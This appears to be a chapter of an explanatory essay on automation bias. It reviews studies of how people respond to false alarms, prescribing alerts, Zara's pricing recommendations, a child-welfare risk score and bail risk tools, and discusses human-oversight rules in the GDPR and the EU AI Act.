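At a 15.5% chance of forgery, checking an alarm is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than about 6.5 times the cost of the check. A phone call that costs 100 yuan of her time is well worth making to protect a loan of 100,000 yuan, but not to prevent a 500-yuan mistake. She may also be able to rule out many alarms at a glance, for example if she recognises the unusual typeface that the software flagged. Ignoring many alarms can therefore be sensible, even though each one raises the chance of a forgery from 2% to 15.5%.

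### Moving the threshold

The software sounds an alarm when a statement looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The table shows this trade-off for software whose ability to tell forgeries from genuine statements stays the same (a d′ of 2.56).

| Threshold | Forgeries flagged | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
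|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 198 | 2 | About 3,980 | 5% |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Higher | 140 | 60 | 203 | 41% |
| Highest | 100 | 100 | 51 | 66% |

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually choose a very low threshold because they want to miss as few critical events as possible. But each further reduction adds more false alarms per extra detection. Moving from the "higher" threshold to the "low" one adds about 19 false alarms for each extra forgery flagged, and moving from "low" to "very low" adds about 167.

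This counts only what the software flags, not what officers do about it. People who experience many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose officers check 90% of alarms at the higher threshold, where 41% are true, but only a random 25% at the very low threshold, where 5% are true. They would catch 126 forgeries at the higher threshold and about 50 at the very low one, even though the software flags more forgeries at the very low threshold.

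### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The value left that range in half of the 80 scored trials. Some students had no aid, and the others had one that alerted them to these events with varying accuracy. The researchers told students with an imperfect aid which kind of error to expect.

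| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials with no failure | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Average response time to a correctly announced failure | 0.91 seconds (no announcement) | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms made students slower to respond to real failures than they would have been without an aid. These students still agreed with 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones, so they were probably checking the gauge before each answer. Misses did not slow responses to alarms, but they made students less willing to trust the aid when it was silent, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

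However, false alarms also reduced students' reliance on the alarm's silence. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. The alarms may also have been distracting, since the aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials. The experiment is therefore a poor model of an alarm that rarely sounds, because the students had few silent trials in which to rely on the aid.

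In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, they saw either a red light, which meant the digit was present, or a green light, which meant it was absent. Each light was sometimes wrong, and students learned after each answer whether they had been right.

Changing the accuracy of the green light from 75% to 95% made no significant difference to how students responded to the red one. But the red light's accuracy affected how they responded to the green one. When the green light was 90% accurate, students relied on it if the red light was 95% accurate, but not at all if the red light was 75% accurate. The two lights were equally visible, so this can't be simply because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more, and so stop trusting the green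 light as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system. In every group, students would have done better by always following the lights.

False alarms don't always reduce compliance. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and found them especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

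### Right, wrong and missing alerts in electronic prescribing

Hospitals use software that warns physicians when a prescription looks dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested such alerts with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and one medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient.

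For three patients, the students knew they had no alerts. For another three, an alert correctly identified the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, the system missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. When an alert appeared, students could remove the medicine or give a reason for overriding the alert. They could also look up any medicine in a reference guide. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong.

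| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions when they knew that nobody was checking, and 77.8% when they thought the software was. This shows how much harm it can do to wrongly trust the software when it gives no alert. But the false alert may have contributed to the higher figure, because it always appeared in the same scenario as the missing alert. A student who had just removed a safe medicine may have thought she had already dealt with the patient's problem.

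If both kinds of error are counted equally, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 patients, and wrong alerts added about 86. If these rates held, alerts would reduce total errors when they were wrong for fewer than a third of patients.

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and made others more complex, with eight medicines to prescribe instead of three. Neither change significantly affected how often wrong alerts misled them. Students with wrong alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of simple cases, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75% of complex ones. The added complexity may not have made errors much harder to spot, because students without alerts missed them about as often in complex cases (48.3%) as in simple ones (45.8%).

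A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), looked at how students used the reference guide. In scenarios where they opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 18.2% when the alerts were correct and 26.6% when they were wrong. Students who did not look up the relevant medicine were generally more likely to be misled. But 45.9% of those who looked up the safe medicine after a false alert still left it out, although the guide contradicted the alert.

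Overload does not seem to explain these errors. The analysis cites an earlier finding that students who missed dangerous prescriptions experienced less mental load than those who caught them. The students who missed them may have put in less effort because they expected the software to check the prescriptions.

### Override rates and alert fatigue

Lyell's students complied too readily with false alerts, but physicians at work override most of the alerts they see. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review not yet peer-reviewed, estimates that physicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

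Override rates don't show how many overrides were mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians compared patients' records with published guidelines to judge whether overrides were justified.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
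| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |
| Older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Two of the studies in intensive care found similar override rates for drug-interaction alerts, about 92% and 87%. The reviewers' table lists 82% of the overrides as justified in one study and none in the other. Each study used its own criteria for a justified override, so part of this gap may come from how the overrides were judged rather than from what the physicians did.

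Many justified overrides involve what engineers call nuisance alarms, which are correct but annoying because they ignore the context. For example, a physician might receive an allergy alert about a drug that her patient has taken safely for years. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes another alert that physicians had good reason to dismiss. It asked them to verify a patient's home medicines, but fired if they opened the process before the pharmacist had finished.

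An override is not always a refusal. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), physicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten of these overrides, they said they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those are reasonable responses if the physicians followed through, but the override reasons alone don't show whether they did.

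Unjustified overrides are often blamed on alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, start to dismiss them regardless of merit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that physicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss the occasional one that could have prevented harm.

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of fatigue, and three that reported inappropriate overrides. They argue that physicians dismissing alerts out of fatigue would override every type at a similarly high rate. Physicians who override some types much more than others may instead be judging relevance, perhaps badly.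 The researchers recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses below an established baseline.

In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes could affect how the body processes certain painkillers. The override rate was 60% for patients who had already taken such a drug, but the published counts imply only about 4% for the others. It also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The clinicians seem to have overridden alerts selectively, though a patient who has tolerated a painkiller before could still be harmed by it later.

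If physicians are tired of irrelevant alerts, removing some should help. One hospital did this after a survey described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025). Physicians complained most about an alert on a pharmacy deadline and one about reduced reimbursement for patients with many prescriptions. If physicians instead misunderstand an important alert, Ray and colleagues suggest making the danger clearer. Removing such alerts could leave physicians unaware of real risks.

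### Interruptive, passive and graded alerts

An interruptive alert stops the user until she responds, while a passive one appears on the screen and lets her carry on. Passive alerts cost less time but are easier to miss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often three levels of alert stopped a questionable prescription at one hospital:

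| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The form of the alert probably accounts for much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. The hospital used reminders for problems it considered less serious, which physicians might have ignored in any form. A high compliance rate for mandatory alerts is also weak evidence that physicians agreed with them. If an alert leaves the physician no practical way to continue, a false alarm can block a treatment the patient needs.

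Grading can also make each alert more informative. With a yes-or-no alarm at the "low" threshold in the earlier example, an officer knows only that a flagged statement has a 15.5% chance of being forged. If the software instead showed a red warning for statements above the "highest" threshold and a yellow one for those between the two thresholds, 66% of the 151 red warnings would be true, compared with 8% of the 1,009 yellow ones. The officer could phone the bank about every red warning and take a quick look at the statement after a yellow one. But 80 of the 180 flagged forgeries would be among the yellow warnings, and if officers treated yellow warnings as the hospital's physicians treated reminders, they would catch about one of those 80.

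## Compliance in workplaces and under the law

Unlike the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, physicians at work know their patients, have others waiting and are accountable for what happens. Field data from a clothing retailer, a child-welfare hotline and the US courts give some idea of how people comply under such conditions, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the systems or their designs at random.

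### Markdown prices at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country decides how far to cut prices each week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe how managers did this before they had a decision-support system. A weekly report divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to predict when each price category would sell out. If the stock would outlast the sale, managers usually cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set in later weeks.

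A shop can sometimes earn more by leaving some of its stock unsold. Suppose it has 100 coats and could sell 80 of them at €40 or all 100 at €30. It would take in €3,200 at the higher price and €3,000 at the lower one.

Zara's system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would maximise revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere and expected managers to follow it voluntarily, since their pay rose with the revenue they generated. Managers of countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override it. Franchise managers could ignore it altogether. In the winter 2010 sale, they responded as follows:

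| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers at Zara often cut prices that the system had recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut they made was 19.9%. They were also more likely to override the system when stock was selling slowly, by about one percentage point for each extra week until a category would sell out. They seem to have kept applying their old rule after the company gave them a tool built for a different goal.

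The managers' workload had a less consistent effect. Each additional price category in a product group made own-store managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation. It made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to do so, though this result is only weakly significant. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters in Spain, overrode more because they felt they had to prove themselves to their colleagues, but this is a guess.

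Overriding recommendations may also have saved effort at Zara, because merging two categories meant fewer decisions the following week. In other businesses, taking any action requires effort. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes research in which hotel managers struggled to adjust room prices because the system produced so many recommendations.

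In summer 2011, Zara's interface began to display the measure that the system was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. A manager may not know whether a score of 46 is good, but she can tell that it is better than last year's 43.

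Because Zara changed the interface for everyone at once, the researchers compared franchises with Zara's own stores:

effect = change in franchises' adherence − change in own stores' adherence

The first change had no significant effect. After the second, franchises' adherence rose by 9.4 to 9.6 percentage points relative to own stores.

This calculation assumes that adherence in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Own-store managers were a somewhat unusual comparison group because they had helped to develop the interface, and adherence at the franchises may have been catching up anyway. The researchers account for experience with the system, which partly answers this objection. They also rule out the explanation that the new display merely reminded managers to use the system, because the first change would have done that too.

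The effect was largest among the franchise managers who had complied least. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without a new display, since people with an unusually low rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

Most of the evidence suggests that Zara's managers would have earned more by overriding less. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that revenue was lower for managers who overrode the recommendations more often. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose. But a manager in a country with falling demand might override more and earn less, and neither comparison shows whether a particular override was a mistake. The pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good on average.

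Incentives don't easily explain the overrides, because the managers' pay already rewarded revenue. They may have believed that clearing stock was the way to earn revenue, and the display still showed stock and speed of sales prominently. Even seeing the revenue figure did not noticeably change their behaviour until they had something to compare it with.

### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

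Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation, or "screen in". A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or subject a family to a needless investigation, whereas Zara's managers risked only money by ignoring their system. The hotline workers listen to the call and can consult records of the family's previous contact with public services, including the criminal courts.

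In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condensed these records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call as a "mandatory" screen-in. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged call.

The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because a fault made some of the tool's searches of family records return zero when there was something to count. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the tool flagged some calls it should not have and missed others it should have flagged. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers followed the tool when it was wrong.

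Workers screened in 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged in error. The 57% overstates the effect of the false flags, because workers screened in about 45% of calls overall and would have investigated some of the wrongly flagged ones anyway. A later analysis found only 41 such calls, so the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

The evidence about scores that were too low is stronger. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they investigated in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Workers apparently noticed signs of danger that the score had missed, and were often right.

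However, the fault did not affect calls at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that even the correct score would not have shown. Findings also exist only for the families that investigators visited. If a worker trusted a low score and screened out a child who was in danger, the mistake would not appear in these figures.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalyzed the data with a statistical model that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They again found that workers caught scores that were too low. But the odds of screening in were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged calls as for unflagged calls that deserved similar scores. The wrongly flagged calls were also less likely to lead to services. With only 41 cases, neither difference met the researchers' standard of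 significance, but together they are weak evidence of automation bias.

The two analyses are compatible. Workers seem to have screened in falsely flagged calls less often than correctly flagged ones, which looks like sound judgement, but more often than they would have without a flag, which looks like automation bias.

Requiring a supervisor's approval may have contributed. Like the memo in the earlier example of the loan officer, it makes an override take more effort, and a worker who has to explain herself may decide that an investigation is easier. The county may consider this acceptable, because it wanted workers to investigate the highest-scoring calls. Workers needed approval only to screen out a call, so the requirement gave them no reason to hesitate before investigating a call with a low score.

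The workers took the tool into account. In Fogliato and colleagues' sample, screen-in rates rose from 65% to 77% for calls that should have been flagged and fell from 61% to 49% for other calls. The share of investigated calls that led to services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led the county to reopen an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%. These are comparisons over time, so the tool may not account for all of the change.

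The workers' discretion also led to a smaller racial disparity than the score alone would have. They screened in 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the figures would have been 66% and 51% if the county had screened in the same number of calls by score alone. The workers' gap of nine percentage points was the same as before the county adopted the tool. They did not follow the score more closely for one group than the other, but they also considered other facts.

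These workers may have caught errors that participants in experiments often miss because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Experience may also have helped, since many had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, but it is not possible to tell from the data.

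The tool did not show reasons for its scores, and it is hard to say whether reasons would have helped. If it had listed "previous investigations: 0" for a family that a worker knew well, she might have discovered the fault within days. But she might also have accepted the list as a summary of the records and not opened them.

Employees have sometimes improved on a system because they knew or cared about something it left out. Fogliato and colleagues cite van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), who found that store managers could complement an automated ordering system by considering the cost of handling goods in the shop. They also cite Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), whose field experiment with merchants in the automotive industry led them to question how much discretion managers should have. Expertise evidently helps only when it bears on the system's mistakes and the expert uses it in the right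 cases.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges have expertise, great authority and a public reputation to protect. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require money bail. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithmic tool in these decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). One aim was to reduce the number of people in jail.

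Law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the tool became mandatory (The Intercept, 2020). The increase was larger for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, however, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

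A six-month study would have made the reform look successful. Most of the experiments described earlier lasted less than a day, so they could have measured only the initial response.

Accountability is a plausible cause of the judges' drift, though the figures don't establish the cause. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, the victim's family and the newspapers can trace the crime to her decision. If she detains someone who would have committed no crime, nobody finds out. She therefore has more to fear from following a mistaken recommendation to release than from overriding a correct one. Each time she hears of a released defendant who reoffended, she may become a little more cautious, much as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes.

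The effect of accountability on compliance probably depends on what people have to answer for. In Skitka's research, people who felt accountable checked the automation more carefully. A judge who had to justify every detention of a low-risk defendant would instead face pressure to comply, as the hotline workers did when they wanted to screen out a flagged call.

A judge may also worry about how her use of the tool looks. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial release decisions, points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge who thinks the public distrusts the score might override it to protect her own standing, even if she has no doubts about the case.

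The return to old habits does not prove that decisions became worse. Release rates measure how often judges followed the tool's more lenient recommendations, but not whether the defendants they detained would have committed crimes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses methods that account for this missing information. It found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

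If a court banned overrides, nine in ten judges would make better decisions, but the court would lose the tenth judge's knowledge. An average across judges would hide this difference, and the court could not identify the tenth judge from her compliance rate alone.

Differences between judges also undermine one reason for adopting such tools. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, explain that supporters hoped the tools would standardise decisions, but that the tools' effects depend on how judges use them. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, likewise found that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessment and are divided over its use in sentencing. If one judge follows a recommendation to release and another ignores it, one defendant may be released while a similar defendant is detained.

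Uneven compliance can also widen racial gaps. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that judges in whiter Kentucky counties complied more, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns would increase the gap in detention even if the tool treated everyone alike.

Judges can also be selective in the other direction. In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentences that official guidelines recommended. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Bushway and colleagues (2012) found that judges became more lenient when an error made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Like the hotline workers, the judges caught one kind of mistake better than the other.

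### When a recommendation counts as a decision

How often people follow a system can change its legal status. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

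Suppose the bakery owner's lender operated in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if its system refused him without human involvement, but not if an officer weighed the recommendation and decided for herself, because the decision would then not be solely automated. It is less clear whether Article 22 would apply if she always followed the recommendation.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on whether producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. The agency could argue that it made no decision, because the bank granted or refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people could lose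 the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR because one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

Charlotte Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, writes in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024) that the bank employees in the case were formally responsible for checking the score but systematically relied on it, so their intervention was not meaningful. On this reading, a lender can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by asking an officer to click "confirm".

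Under the ruling, an agency's legal position depends partly on how its customers use its scores. Two banks could buy the same score and display it in the same way, but officers at one might give it little weight while those at the other refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The agency would then have made an automated decision only for the second bank's applicants.

An overall agreement rate is a poor test of whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Officers might refuse all 20 applicants with low scores without reading their files, then refuse 30 of the 80 applicants with high scores for their own reasons. Their decisions would match the score in only 70% of cases, even though the score alone determined the 20 refusals. Officers at another lender might examine every file and still agree with a very accurate score 97% of the time. A lender that wanted to show that its officers made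 a real difference would need better evidence, such as what they decided before seeing the score or how many known errors they caught.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so these duties could cover the model that scores the bakery owner.

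*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Whether people can provide the oversight

Regulators have good reasons to want a person involved. Barot argues that some decisions require someone to consider ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as an estimate of likelihood. A person can also notice an error that the designers did not foresee, as the hotline workers did. The bakery owner may find it easier to contest a refusal if someone at the lender has the authority to change it.

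But people who have the right to override a system may not use it well. Barot acknowledges that human intervention can make outcomes worse, and describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw the system's recommendations performed about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not.

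Ben Green, who ran the experiment on risk scores with Chen, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies may do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe. An agency can cite human oversight to justify adopting the algorithm, then blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

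Green's first claim has considerable support. Sele and Chugunova's participants failed to step in when the algorithm's recommendations were badly wrong, and most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study made poor decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Making overseers aware of automation bias may help only partly, since explaining the possible errors helped only partly in Skitka's experiment.

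The hotline is the strongest evidence against a general claim that people cannot do the job. But the workers there had the original records, time to read them and experience of deciding without a score. Few of these conditions are features of the software, so a provider could comply with Article 14 and sell its system to an employer whose staff have two minutes per case. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it is harder for a law to ensure that these people also have a reason to disagree. Barot notes that if an organisation holds the algorithm responsible for its decisions, overriding the algorithm can seem risky to an employee, because she alone will have to answer for doing so.

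Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. This would take longer than writing a human review requirement into a policy, and test results from one group of staff might not hold for their successors or, as in Kentucky, for the same people four years later. But it would require agencies to look for errors that their staff fail to catch. Allegheny County learned how well its workers could catch errors only because its tool broke. A lender could test this ability in its officers by planting scoring errors in their training cases.
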